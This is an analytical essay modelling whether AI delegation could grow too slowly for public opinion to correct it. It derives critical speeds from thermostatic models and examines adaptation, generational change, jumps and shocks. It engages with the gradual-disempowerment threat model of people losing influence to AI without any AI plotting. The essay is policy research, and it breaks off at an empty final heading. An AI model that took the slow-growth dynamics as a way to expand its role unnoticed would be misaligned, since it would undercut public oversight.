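# Can AI delegation grow too slowly for the public to correct it? Speed thresholds in thermostatic models of opinion

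## The thermostat model and the problem of slow change

The thermostatic model is a political science theory of how public opinion and government policy affect each other. When people have more of something than they want, such as military spending, they ask for less. Politicians who hope to be re-elected cut back, and the complaints die down. Researchers have tested the model mostly on public budgets, but the same reasoning should apply as people hand over work and decisions to AI systems. If the share of decisions made by AI rises a little every year, and people come to see each year's level as normal, will a majority ever say it is too high?

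A hypothetical example shows how AI delegation could grow too slowly for the public to correct it. Suppose AI systems decide 10 percent of loan applications in some country, and the typical citizen thinks that is about right. The share then rises by 2 percentage points a year, while the share the citizen prefers follows two years behind. In the second year, AI decides 14 percent and the citizen prefers 10, and the gap stays at 4 points from then on. If people tolerate a gap of up to 5 points, AI's share can reach 60 percent after 25 years without an objection. If the share instead rises by 3 points a year, the gap reaches 6 points in the second year, and people object while AI still decides only 16 percent of applications.

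Whether real people behave like this is an empirical matter. So is the speed at which AI's share is in fact growing.

### The thermostat and the furnace

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, took the name of the model from the device on the wall. A household sets the dial to 20 degrees. If the room is at 17, the thermostat signals for heat, and once the room reaches 20 the signal stops. In politics, as Soroka and Wlezien put it in *Degrees of Democracy*, the public is the thermostat and the policymakers are the furnace. Wlezien wrote the idea as a subtraction:

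R = P* − P

P is the actual level of policy, such as the defense budget, and P* is the level the public prefers. R is the *relative preference*, which is how much more people want than they have, or how much less if R is negative. R is 3 in the cold room and would be −2 in a room at 22 degrees.

"The public" here means its median member, the person in the middle when people are ranked by how much defense spending they want. If the budget is too big for that person, it is also too big for everyone who wants less, and together they make a majority. Wlezien needed to assume only that some people want more spending than others. He thought it would "border on the absurd" to suppose that people have a specific budget figure in mind.

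Stuart Soroka gave an example in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a podcast interview with him and Wlezien. Going into 1980, Americans wanted much more defense spending. Ronald Reagan's administration spent much more, and over the next several years the demand for further increases fell. On the thermostatic reading, demand fell because people had got the increase they wanted, even if their views on how strong the military ought to be had not changed.

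The subtraction covers only the first half of the model, in which the public reacts to policy. The second half, in which policy reacts to the public, is more disputed, and without it public opinion could not correct policy. The political scientist Martin Gilens compared polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what became law within four years, and concluded that when Americans of low and middle income disagree with the affluent, policy hardly responds to them. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) traces this result to Gilens's decision to look only at proposals on which the income groups differed by more than 10 points, which distorts the comparison. Enns thinks Gilens's data cannot settle whether some income groups have more influence on policy than others. For the public as a whole, though, Enns finds that policy change does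 follow opinion, even after allowing for business lobbies and other interest groups. This evidence concerns American laws and policies, so it leaves open whether a bank or a hospital would respond to a public that wanted it to use less AI.

### Why surveys record only "more" or "less"

Pollsters almost never ask people what level of a policy they want. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) uses the standard American example, the General Social Survey. Since 1973, its interviewers have asked whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on welfare, health and other areas. The answers measure R but not P*, so researchers have to approximate P* with things they expect to move it, such as the state of the economy or, for defense, how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union.

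P* is an *absolute preference*. *Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) uses an imaginary electorate to explain how this differs from wanting government to do more or less. Voters are spread along a line from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. One third of voters are to the left of both parties, one third are between them and one third are to the right. Under the Democrats, only the left-hand third says that government should do more. When the Republicans take over, the middle third joins them, and the share asking for more rises from 33 to 67 percent, although no voter's position has changed.

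Slow change may leave R the same even when policy moves a long way, because R does not change if policy and the preferred level move by the same amount. In the loan example, R stays at −4 from the second year onward. A pollster who asked every year whether AI was deciding too many loans, too few or about the right number would get much the same answers when AI decided 14 percent of them as when it decided 60 percent. The poll would not show that the typical citizen's absolute preference had risen from 10 percent to 56 percent in the meantime. A steady "about right" is therefore weak evidence that people have what they would have chosen at the start.

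Wlezien found that between 25 and 50 percent of respondents, depending on the topic and the year, chose the middle answer, "about the right amount", and that the median person was often among them. Some of these people were close to saying "too much" and some close to saying "too little". So people do not ask for a change while the level stays within a band around the one they prefer, and the width of that band matters a great deal when the level rises slowly.

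### Delegation, the opinion gap and public correction

*AI delegation* means handing AI systems work or decisions that people used to handle. A bank that lets a model approve loans is delegating, and so is a traveler who lets an assistant pick the hotel. Using AI for something nobody did before is not delegation. A loan officer who looks at a model's score before deciding has delegated at most part of the decision, and how large a part is hard to say if the officer nearly always agrees with the score. The extent of delegation is the percentage of a stated kind of work or decision that has been handed to AI. The kind has to be stated because AI could handle most of a country's small loans and hardly any of its large ones.

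The *actual level*, L, is how much people and firms delegate now. The *preferred level*, L*, is how much the median member of the public wants delegated. The *opinion gap* is the difference between them:

G = L − L*

G is positive when there is more delegation than people want, whereas Wlezien's R is positive when people want more than they have. If delegation is at 14 percent and people prefer 10, G = 4 and R = −4. The opposite sign is convenient because the question here is about too much delegation. The two also have different units in practice. G is in points of delegation, but the usual survey measure of R subtracts the percentage of people who give one answer from the percentage who give the other. A 20-point lead for "too much" over "too little" in a poll therefore doesn't mean that the public wants 20 points less delegation.

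*Adaptation* occurs when people's preferred level moves toward the actual one, as if a thermostat's setting drifted toward the room's current temperature. *Tolerance* is the largest opinion gap that people accept without demanding a correction, and it appears in surveys as the band of "about right" answers. Together they suggest a *critical speed* of growth, below which the gap never exceeds the tolerance. With a two-year lag and a tolerance of 5 points, as in the loan example, the critical speed is 2.5 points a year.

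*Public correction* means a demand for less delegation that is strong enough to change what governments or firms do. Examples would be voters winning a law that requires a human to sign off on every refused loan, or a firm bringing back human staff because customers were leaving. A poll in which most people say they are uneasy would not count unless it led governments or firms to act. A company's decision to drop an unprofitable AI system would not count either. A gap larger than the tolerance is necessary for a correction but does not guarantee one, because governments or firms must also respond to the public, which is the second half of the model.

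Wlezien built the model on the federal budget, which he chose because Congress sets it every year and it states the government's commitment in dollars. No one votes on the yearly level of AI delegation. Firms and individuals bring it about, mostly one purchase or habit at a time, and newspapers have no annual figure to report. The public's reaction depends on what it can find out, and even a published budget may not be enough. Wlezien found little sign of a reaction on foreign aid, space and crime, where he thought people took in little about spending decisions. Soroka and Wlezien later studied coverage in 17 newspapers and on six television stations. They told the Niskanen Center that coverage reflected spending, and opinion reflected coverage, for defense, welfare and health but not for education or the environment.

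Coggins and colleagues think that most voters do not follow spending at all, but infer it from which party holds the White House and roughly what each party stands for. On this view, the thermostat works only for issues on which the parties regularly take opposite sides. It does not apply to national parks or space travel, where governments of both parties do much the same. Van Hauwaert and colleagues find that people respond to total social spending as well as to the president's party. Neither signal looks strong for AI delegation, which has no budget line and which firms can extend whoever is president. People might therefore fail to object simply because they do not know how far delegation has gone, and better statistics might fix that. Adaptation is a different problem, because people could know the exact figure each year and still find it acceptable.

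### Gradual disempowerment is a different argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could slowly lose influence to AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because these systems could not run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems become the cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles, people lose much of their leverage. This can happen without any AI system plotting it, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to competitors that don't, and a government that holds back worries about rival states.

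They then ask whether people would notice and stop it, and answer "Not necessarily", because the economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing law and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and shares them out, citizens depend for their income on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, which gives the state new power over them. If the state protects the culture from AI-made content, it gains a say over what people may read and watch.

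In thermostat terms, this argument is mostly about whether the furnace responds. People might clearly see what was happening, want less of it and say so, without any effect. Part of the argument concerns the dial, which represents what the public wants. Companies may shape those preferences, and Kulveit and colleagues grant in a footnote that culture forms preferences as well as reflecting them. In these cases someone or something is pushing preferences along, whereas adaptation only requires people to spend time living with the new level. Kulveit and colleagues also don't estimate how quickly preferences follow the actual level, or name a speed below which no objection would form.

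Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes the risk worse and leave out the negative feedback that would hold it back, such as organized opposition and changes of attitude. This is a little harsh, because they do discuss checks and balances and argue that these can fail. But they have no worked-out account of a public that reacts to the level of delegation, and the thermostat is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing. Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they think AI is and where they think it is going, as well as to what it has done so far. This is a problem for the adaptation argument, because citizens who looked ahead might object to the 60 percent share while it was still at 14 percent.

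So the adaptation argument needs its own evidence that preferred levels of delegation move toward actual ones, and that they move fast enough to keep the gap within people's tolerance while delegation grows. It also differs from the argument of Kulveit and colleagues about which speeds are dangerous. They worry, among other things, that AI will spread faster than regulators can adapt and faster than a culture can learn to resist its harmful uses. A slower pace helps with those problems, but under adaptation it also keeps the public from objecting.

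## The speed below which the gap stays small

The loan example had a critical speed because the preferred share followed the actual share with a lag of exactly two years. Few people change their minds that regularly. A more natural assumption is that preferences drift toward the actual level, quickly when they are far from it and slowly when they are close. This assumption also gives a critical speed, which we can derive with two equations and some school algebra.

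### How the gap settles

Wlezien allowed that the level people favor "itself can change", but he looked for the causes outside the policy. Under adaptation the policy itself is a cause, and the simplest way to write this is

dL*/dt = α(L − L*)

The left side is the speed at which the preferred level changes, in points a year. On the right, α is the adaptation rate, the fraction of the remaining distance to the actual level that the preferred level covers per year. If α is 0.2 and people have 20 points more delegation than they want, their preferred level rises at 4 points a year. If they have 5 points more, it rises at 1 point a year. The adaptation time, 1/α, is five years here. If delegation stopped growing, the preferred level would rise until it met the actual level, so adaptation in this basic model is complete.

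A thermometer follows the same equation. *Improved time constant of a newly released air temperature sensor* (Burt, 2025) gives the speed at which the reading changes as the difference between the air temperature and the reading, divided by a time constant. The World Meteorological Organization recommends a response time of 20 seconds or less for air sensors. If a thermometer with a 20-second time constant hangs in air that warms steadily by 0.3 degrees a minute, its reading eventually lags the air temperature by 20 seconds, so it stays 0.1 degrees too low.

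Now let delegation rise at a steady speed v. The gap G = L − L* widens by v each year and narrows by however much the preferred level rises:

dG/dt = v − αG

Suppose delegation grows by 3 points a year and α is still 0.2. When the gap is 5 points, the preferred level rises by 1 point a year, so the gap widens by 2 points a year. When the gap is 10 points, it widens by only 1 point a year. At 15 points, the preferred level also rises by 3 points a year, so the gap stays constant. For any speed v, setting dG/dt to zero gives a settled gap of v/α.

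If the gap starts at zero, its whole path is

G(t) = (v/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

where e is about 2.718. The bracket starts at 0 and climbs toward 1, reaching 0.63 after one adaptation time and 0.95 after three. These times do not depend on v. A public that starts with some other gap ends up at v/α as well.

The same formula appears in control engineering. *Transient Response and Steady-State Response* (Alaa, 2025), a lecture on the subject, applies it to a system with time constant T that follows a "ramp", a signal that rises by one unit per unit of time. The error is T(1 − e^(−t/T)), which settles at T. Engineers want T to be small because the error is a fault. The public's lag has a different meaning, because a public that adapts quickly has a small gap and therefore little to complain about.

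People demand a correction when the gap exceeds their tolerance, θ. The gap approaches v/α from below and never passes it, so a correction starts only if v/α is greater than θ, or in other words if

v > αθ

The critical speed is therefore αθ. It doubles if people adapt twice as fast or tolerate a gap twice as large.

Any growth below the critical speed still leaves a gap, and the gap is proportional to the speed. At 1 point a year with α at 0.2, people have 5 points more delegation than they want for as long as the growth lasts. The public is mildly dissatisfied but does not act.

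The speed at which delegation grows, v, cannot be compared directly with the rate at which people adapt, α, because v is in points a year and α is a fraction per year. Comparing 3 points a year with 20 percent a year also requires the tolerance, θ. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) studies the same problem for the climate and divides the tolerable distance by the speed, which gives a time. For delegation, θ/v is the number of years that growth takes to cover the tolerance, and people object if this is less than the time they need to adapt. With a tolerance of 15 points and growth of 3 points a year, it is five years, exactly the adaptation time.

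### The example in numbers

Take θ = 15 points and α = 0.2 a year, so that the critical speed is 3 points a year. The formula gives these gaps, in points, for three speeds:

| Speed of growth | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 20 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 3 points a year | 4.9 | 9.5 | 14.7 | 15 |
| 10 points a year | 16.5 | 31.6 | 49.1 | 50 |

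The 49.1-point gap is hypothetical, because a share cannot rise by 10 points a year for 20 years. Starting from zero, it would reach 100 percent after ten years, when the gap would be 43 points. With nothing left to delegate, the gap would then shrink to about 6 points by year 20. If no correction had come by then, the public would have largely got used to complete delegation.

When delegation grows at 10 points a year, the gap passes 15 points after 1.8 years, by which time delegation has risen by 18 points. At 4 points a year, this takes almost seven years and delegation rises by 28 points. At 3.1 points a year, barely above the critical speed, it takes 17 years and delegation rises by 53 points. Among speeds that provoke an objection, slower growth therefore takes delegation much further before the public objects. In the fifteenth year, pollsters could not distinguish growth at 3.1 points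 a year from growth at 2.9, which never provokes an objection.

Both values are illustrations. With the same tolerance, an adaptation time of ten years would give a critical speed of 1.5 points a year, and one of two years would give 7.5. For a given tolerance, the critical speed therefore depends on how quickly people adapt, which has to be measured.

### Other ways of remembering the past

The drift equation implies that the preferred level is an average of all past levels, in which the weight of each past level shrinks by a constant proportion every year. Real people may instead compare today with the past decade as a whole, or with the year they started work.

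Under steady growth the shape of the memory turns out not to matter. A level from ten years ago is lower than today's by ten times v, and a level from two years ago by two times v. Averaged over everything people remember, the reference point is lower than today's level by v times the average age of the remembered levels. Hence

gap = speed × average age
critical speed = tolerance ÷ average age

Forecasters use the same rule. They often predict next month's sales from an average of past months, which lags when sales are rising. *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) shows that the lag equals the average age of the data. An equal-weight average of the last m periods has an average age of (m + 1)/2. For weights that fade at rate α, the average age is α + 2α(1 − α) + 3α(1 − α)² + …, which equals 1/α. An equal-weight average of nine periods and a fading average with α = 0.2 both have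 an average age of five.

In the nine-period case, if delegation has risen by 3 points a year, the last nine years' levels were 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 27 points below this year's, which averages to 15 points below. A public that gives nine years equal weight and forgets the rest therefore has the same critical speed as one whose memory fades at 20 percent a year. After growth begins, the gap reaches its settled size in exactly nine years with the nine-year average, while with the fading average it gets closer to that size but never quite reaches it. The loan example also fits the rule, since all the weight was on the level two years earlier and the critical speed is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5.

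Because the rule uses the average age of the levels people remember, even a small weight on old levels can greatly lower the critical speed. Suppose people give 90 percent of the weight to recent levels with an average age of two years, and 10 percent to the level 30 years ago. The average age rises from 2 to 4.8 years, and with a tolerance of 15 points the critical speed falls from 7.5 to about 3.1 points a year. If the 10 percent stays permanently on the starting level, which is called incomplete adaptation, that level gets a year older every year, so the average age grows without limit, the gap never settles, and there is no critical speed.

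### Animals, climate and nerves

Other sciences have arrived at the same critical speed, and their versions show where it might fail for public opinion.

Evolutionary biologists ask how fast the climate can change before a species dies out. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews models in which steady warming shifts the best value of some trait, such as body size, and the population evolves to follow it. At first evolution is slow and the population falls behind. The further it falls behind, the stronger natural selection becomes, until the trait changes as fast as its best value does and the gap stays constant. If that gap is so large that the animals no longer replace themselves, the population shrinks and usually soon dies out. The critical rate of change, above which the gap grows this large, is proportional to the genetic variation in the trait,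 which determines how quickly the population can follow and so corresponds to α.

In these models, a population's ability to follow change is linked to its ability to survive at a distance from the best value. Weak selection does less harm at any given distance, but it also makes the population follow further behind. Populations can bear the fastest change when selection is fairly strong, but not extremely strong. In delegation, α and θ could be linked in a similar way, although writing the critical speed as αθ suggests that they can be chosen separately. People with firm views about AI might both adapt slowly and tolerate little, while people who hardly care might adapt quickly and tolerate a lot. The critical speed could then differ between the two groups far more than either α or θ does.

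Ashwin and colleagues describe a climate system that follows a moving equilibrium and "tips" into another state when it falls too far behind. In the simplest version, with a single variable, the distance it lags behind is the speed of the drift divided by the rate of recovery, as with v/α. In both the biological and the climate case, the disaster is crossing the limit on that distance. With delegation, crossing the limit sets off the public's defense, and the worry is that growth never crosses it.

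The closest parallel is a nerve, which also doesn't respond to a change that is too slow. In 1936 the physiologist A. V. Hill proposed that a nerve's threshold rises while an electric current flows through it, a process called accommodation. A current that rises quickly overtakes the threshold and the nerve fires, but if the current rises slowly enough, the threshold stays ahead. *Breakdown of accommodation in nerve* (Hennings, Arendt-Nielsen and Andersen, 2005) explains that the theory predicts a critical slope that a steadily rising current must exceed to excite the nerve. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who published the standard equations for the nerve impulse in 1952, expected the same of their own model. In a passage quoted in *Quantitative Modeling of Currents from a Voltage Gated Ion Channel*, they wrote that a current rising slowly enough would never set off an impulse.

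Hennings and colleagues report that under normal conditions a slowly rising current fires a nerve at nearly the same strength however slowly it rises. Experimenters found the critical slope only in nerve fibers whose resting voltage was already disturbed. One later analysis found that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations lack a critical slope.

To find out why, Hennings and colleagues built a computer model of a motor nerve fiber. With only the ordinary sodium channels, which open and shut within moments, slowly rising currents failed to fire it. When they made 2.5 percent of the sodium channels a type that stays open, every slow current fired the fiber once it was strong enough. As the currents rose more slowly, the strength needed climbed to about twice that of an abrupt current, then leveled off.

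So a current that rises slowly can go higher before a healthy nerve fires, but only up to a fixed level. A public like this would accept more delegation if it came gradually, but would still object at some point, whatever the speed. A very small part that did not adapt was enough to create this limit, just as a 10 percent weight on the starting level is enough in the average-age rule. The nerve result is not evidence about people, but it is a reason not to trust the critical speed merely because the equations are simple and turn up in many places.

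### What happens once people object

Up to this point delegation has grown at the same speed whatever the public thought. The thermostat's second half, in which policy reacts, needs another equation. Let v now be the speed at which firms and governments would extend delegation if nobody objected. Suppose that once the gap exceeds the tolerance, public pressure slows growth in proportion to the excess:

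dL/dt = v − κ(G − θ), when G is greater than θ

κ (kappa) measures how strongly policy responds. With κ = 1, a gap of 20 points is 5 points over the tolerance and takes 5 points a year off the growth of delegation. If κ is zero, people complain without effect.

The preferred level still drifts upward at αG, so the gap settles where

v − κ(G − θ) = αG

which gives G = (v + κθ)/(κ + α). Delegation and the preferred level then rise together at αG, or

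steady speed = α(v + κθ)/(κ + α)

In the example, with v = 10 and κ = 1, the gap settles at about 20.8 points instead of 50, and delegation grows by about 4.2 points a year instead of 10. Growth is 6.5 points a year with a weaker response (κ = 0.2) and 3.3 with a very strong one (κ = 5). The steady speed is a weighted average of v and the critical speed αθ, so a stronger response moves it closer to 3 points a year but never below.

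Correction therefore slows growth without stopping it, because people adapt to delegation. Each year's growth raises the level of delegation the public wants, and policy that responds to the public then allows more. If people did not adapt, α would be zero and growth would stop once delegation stood θ + v/κ, or 25 points, above the starting level. Starting from zero and growing at 10 points a year, delegation would reach 100 percent after 10 years without correction. With correction, it would take about 20 years if κ = 1 and about 29 with the strongest possible response.

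In the model, policy responds to every point of excess delegation, but a majority keeps saying there is too much AI because the pressure to delegate persists. A pollster would find this lasting majority while delegation kept growing by 4 points a year, and it would look as if the government were ignoring its voters.

Delegation falls only if that pressure weakens. Suppose v dropped from 10 to zero after the gap had settled at 20.8 points, perhaps because AI became expensive. The public would reduce delegation by a little over 2 points in about a year. By then the gap would have shrunk to 15 points, partly because people had kept adapting, and the correction would end with delegation only slightly below its old level.

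The floor of αθ depends on people dropping the issue as soon as the gap is back within their tolerance. An aroused public might instead push on until it had exactly what it wanted. Growth would then come in bursts separated by reversals, and could average less than 3 points a year. Because the actual and preferred levels cannot drift apart forever, both rise over a long period at α times the average gap. If the gap averaged 7 points over the whole cycle, delegation would grow by 1.4 points a year. Delegation would stop rising for good only if the gap averaged zero, which would require people to push delegation below their preferred level about as much as it had been above.

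### Adoption that speeds up and slows down

Technologies seldom spread at a constant speed. A few firms try one, then most of them adopt it within a few years, and the last ones follow slowly. The usual formula for this S-shaped curve is

dL/dt = rL(1 − L/K)

K is the final level and r is the growth rate when L is small. The curve is steepest halfway up, at L = K/2, where the formula gives a top speed of rK/4.

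For growth that varies in speed, Ashwin and colleagues show that the distance cannot exceed the highest speed so far divided by the recovery rate. So the gap stays below rK/(4α), and if the steepest part of the curve is no faster than the critical speed, no correction ever starts. The reverse does not hold. A curve can exceed the critical speed for a while without provoking an objection, because the gap needs time to build up and growth slows again before it has done so. With K at 60 percent, θ at 15 points and α at 0.2, three curves compare as follows:

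| Initial growth rate r | Top speed (points a year) | Top speed ÷ α (points) | Largest gap actually reached (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.0 | 15 | 13.0 |
| 0.24 | 3.6 | 18 | just under 15 |
| 0.40 | 6.0 | 30 | 21.3 |

At its steepest, the second curve rises a fifth faster than the critical speed, yet people don't object. On the third curve, people object when delegation reaches about 25 percent, shortly before the halfway point.

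At the bottom of the curve, delegation can grow very fast in percentage terms while the gap stays small. While L is small it grows in proportion to itself, and the gap is a fixed fraction of L, r/(r + α). For the third curve the fraction is two thirds, so the gap is 1 point when AI makes 1.5 percent of decisions and 4 points when it makes 6 percent. Delegation has then quadrupled in under four years, but the gap is still far within the tolerance. One therefore can't tell whether people will object to a use of AI that has "quadrupled" without knowing how many points it has risen.

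The final level also matters, because the preferred level never drops below where it started, so the gap can never exceed the total rise. If AI's share of some kind of decision jumps overnight from zero to 12 percent and stays there, the gap is never more than 12 points, which is within a tolerance of 15. People would object to a second jump of the same size only if it came before they had got used to the first.

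A correction thus requires a rise that is both large enough and fast enough, and yeast cells respond to salt under the same two conditions. In *Rate thresholds in cell signaling have functional and phenotypic consequences*, Thiemicke and Neuert (2023) found that the cells switched on a stress signal only when the salt concentration had passed one threshold and its rate of increase had passed another. The two thresholds have separate mechanisms in the cells. Deleting the gene for a single enzyme, Ptp2, removed the rate threshold but not the concentration threshold, and the cells then responded to slow increases too. In the delegation model, both conditions come from the same tolerance, and the only way to remove the speed condition is to stop people from adapting.

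## Conditions that remove or move the threshold

The critical speed of 3 points a year assumes that people adapt completely and live forever, delegation rises smoothly, nothing surprising happens, and everyone has the same tolerance. Dropping these assumptions one at a time, while keeping the tolerance θ at 15 points and the adaptation rate α at 0.2 a year, shows how much each one matters.

### Preferences that move only part of the way

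Some preferences do not drift all the way to the actual level. A citizen may believe that a human should decide whether a defendant goes to prison, for reasons that years of automated sentencing would not weaken. Coggins and colleagues report that American support for legal abortion has stayed nearly constant since *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that established a right to it. They suspect this is because the federal government rarely acts on the issue, which would have left people with little new policy to get used to.

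Let ρ (rho) be the share of the preferred level that follows the actual level, while the rest, 1 − ρ, stays at the starting level L0. With ρ = 0.8, a citizen who once thought 10 percent was right and has lived with 60 percent for decades wants 50 percent. After the first several years of steady growth, the gap is

G = (1 − ρ)(L − L0) + ρ(v/α)

The second term is the lag from the basic model, a fifth smaller than before. The first term grows with every point of delegation. People object at these times, counting from the start of growth:

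| Speed (points a year) | Complete adaptation | 80 percent adaptation (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | after 55 years, when delegation has risen 55 points |
| 2 | never | after 18 years, 36 points |
| 3 | never | after 8.6 years, 26 points |
| 10 | after 1.8 years, 18 points | after 1.7 years, 17 points |

Under this condition, slower growth only delays the objection. Even if delegation grew so slowly that the lag vanished, a rise of 75 points would still make people object, because a fifth of that rise is 15 points, which is enough to trigger an objection. A healthy nerve has a similar ceiling.

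A share cannot pass 100 percent, however, and growth may end long before that. If delegation rises by K points in all, the fixed part of the preference never adds more than (1 − ρ)K to the gap. When that is less than the tolerance, a critical speed exists again:

critical speed = α(θ − (1 − ρ)K)/ρ

With ρ = 0.8 and a total rise of 60 points, the threshold is 0.75 points a year, so the rise would have to take at least 80 years to avoid an objection. With ρ = 0.9 and a rise from zero to complete delegation, the threshold is 1.1 points a year. A rise that large leads to an objection at every steady speed only if the fixed part is more than 15 percent of the preference.

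It would be very hard to measure in time whether the fixed part of people's preference is above or below 15 percent. After ten years of growth at 1 point a year, the gap is 4.3 points if people adapt completely and 5.5 points if a fifth of their preference never moves. No opinion poll could tell these gaps apart, even though only the second public ever objects.

The fixed part also changes what a correction achieves. With complete adaptation, even the strongest response only slowed delegation to 3 points a year. With a fixed part, delegation can stop. Once it stands still the lag disappears, and only the fixed part of the gap is left to hold back the pressure to delegate. The two balance when delegation has risen by

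(θ + v/κ)/(1 − ρ)

where κ is, as before, how strongly policy responds to each point of excess. With the strongest possible response and ρ = 0.8, this is 75 points. With κ = 1 and firms pushing for 10 points a year, it is 125 points, which no share can reach. People would then object all the way to complete delegation.

### New generations

The fixed part of a person's preference lasts only as long as that person lives. Someone who turns 18 when AI decides 40 percent of loans may take 40 percent as the starting point. Environmental scientists call this shifting baseline syndrome. In the *National Geographic* article *2024 was the hottest year ever*, Stone (2025) traces the idea to fisheries research of the 1990s, in which younger fishers often saw fish stocks as normal when older ones saw them as drastically reduced. The ecologist Masashi Soga told Stone that younger people are also less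 likely than older ones to perceive changes in rainfall or temperature. Most of the climate studies come from lower-income countries, and many concern farmers.

It is less clear how far people revise their idea of normal within their own lives. Ed Maibach, who directs a center for climate communication at George Mason University, told Stone that people do notice changes in their local weather if they have lived there long enough. If people adapt only partly while new generations replace old ones, we would expect roughly this pattern, in which older people remember the earlier weather and younger people do not.

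Suppose that newcomers replace 2 percent of the public each year (μ = 0.02), and that each newcomer's fixed part sits at the level of delegation in the year of arrival. The public's average starting point then follows the actual level, but at 2 percent a year instead of 20, and the gap settles at

G = (1 − ρ)v/μ + ρv/α

With ρ = 0.8 this is 14 times the speed, so the critical speed is 15 ÷ 14, or about 1.1 points a year. Replacement restores the threshold that incomplete adaptation had removed, but at roughly a third of its old value.

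The critical speed depends on how people leave the public. The formula gives everyone the same chance of leaving each year, regardless of age, so the average member has belonged for 50 years. If everyone belonged for exactly 50 years, newcomers would still replace 2 percent of the public each year, but the average member would have belonged for only 25 years. The average age of the remembered levels would be 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 years, and the critical speed would be 1.7 points a year. Real populations are closer to the second case, because most adults die old.

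Replacement makes little difference when growth is fast. At 2 points a year, the public objects after 22 years instead of 18 under the first assumption. At 1 point a year, the public objects after 55 years without newcomers, but never objects with them.

Coggins and colleagues list generational change as one source of "absolute opinion change," which a new president does not reverse. If the parties don't regularly take opposite sides on AI delegation, a generational shift in what people accept could build up with nothing to reverse it. But a generation that looked for its first jobs just as AI took them over might start out wanting less delegation than the current level.

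### Growth that comes in jumps

Delegation often arrives all at once, as when a bank closes its loan desk and switches to a model. If AI's share jumps by J points every T years, the gap just after a jump consists of the new J points and whatever remains of the earlier jumps. Adding these up gives a peak gap of

J + Je^(−αT) + Je^(−2αT) + … = J/(1 − e^(−αT))

Jumps of 12 points every six years average 2 points a year, well below the critical speed. The first jump opens a gap of 12 points, which shrinks to 3.6 before the second jump. The second jump raises the gap to 15.6, and people object, with delegation at 24 points. Later peaks in the gap settle at about 17. If the same growth had come in yearly steps of 2 points, the gap would never have passed 11.

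As a rule of thumb, jumps raise the peak gap by a little more than half the size of one jump. Jumps of 12 points avoid an objection only if they come at least eight years apart, which cuts the critical speed to 1.5 points a year, half its value for smooth growth. A single jump of more than 15 points provokes an objection no matter how long ago the last one was.

The public objects only briefly, because adaptation brings the gap from its peak of 17 points back under 15 in about eight months. If parliament needed a year to pass a law, the public would have stopped asking for it by then. The gap averages 10 points over the six years, the same as under smooth growth, so a pollster who asked every few years could easily miss the short periods of protest.

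How many people object at once also depends on whether they all experience the jump together. A country's share of automated loans may rise smoothly while each customer's own bank changes in jumps. If customers judge by their own bank, and the banks make their 12-point jumps at different times, each customer objects for eight months out of every six years. About 11 percent of customers are then objecting at any moment, and the group changes from year to year. If all the banks jumped in the same month, all customers would object together.

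### Shocks and the length of the wait

In the basic model, growth below 3 points a year never provokes an objection. But the gap also changes for reasons unrelated to the speed of delegation, such as a recession, a film, a scandal or an accident involving an AI system. Some of these shocks will push the gap over the tolerance even when growth is slow, so objections will still occur, though rarely, and the useful question is how often.

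Take many small random shocks, as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it, while adaptation keeps pulling the gap back toward v/α at 20 percent a year. Let the shocks be large enough to keep the gap within 3 points of v/α about two thirds of the time, which means that its standard deviation, s, is 3 points. The distance to the tolerance, measured in standard deviations, is a = (θ − v/α)/s. The average wait before the gap first reaches the tolerance, starting from v/α, is

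(√(2π)/α) ∫₀ᵃ e^(x²/2) Φ(x) dx

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. The e^(x²/2) makes the wait grow explosively with distance:

| Speed (points a year) | Settled gap (points) | Distance to tolerance (standard deviations) | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.3 | about 1,100 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | about 135 |
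| 2 | 10 | 1.7 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 8 |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 points a year shortens the wait for an objection more than thirtyfold. At 1 point a year, delegation takes a century to go from nothing to everything, and the chance that the public objects along the way is roughly 8 percent. At 2 points a year, it takes 50 years, and the chance is about 75 percent. So a public exposed to ordinary shocks will probably object to growth at two thirds of the critical speed, but probably not at one third.

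These waits depend heavily on the size of the shocks. If their standard deviation were 6 points instead of 3, the average wait at 1 point a year would be 30 years instead of 1,100. Forecasting when people will object to slow delegation therefore mostly requires forecasting how much opinion about AI swings from year to year.

A single incident can also push the gap past the threshold. When delegation grows by 1 point a year, the incident has to widen the gap by more than 10 points, but at 2.5 points a year it only has to widen it by more than 2.5. Adaptation takes three and a half years to halve the effect, so incidents that follow each other quickly add up, as closely spaced jumps do.

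An incident may also shrink the tolerance. Stimson (2004), in *Tides of Consent*, argues that people seldom think about public life until a crisis makes them notice what government does. In the month after September 11, 2001, the average approval rating of 14 American governors rose by nine points, although most of them had little to do with the response. If an incident involving AI drew this much attention and cut the tolerance from 15 points to 9, a public with a settled gap of 10 points would start objecting to delegation it had tolerated the week before. But attention can also help whoever is in charge, as it helped those governors, so a crisis that AI systems handled well might raise the preferred level of delegation.

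### People who object at different points

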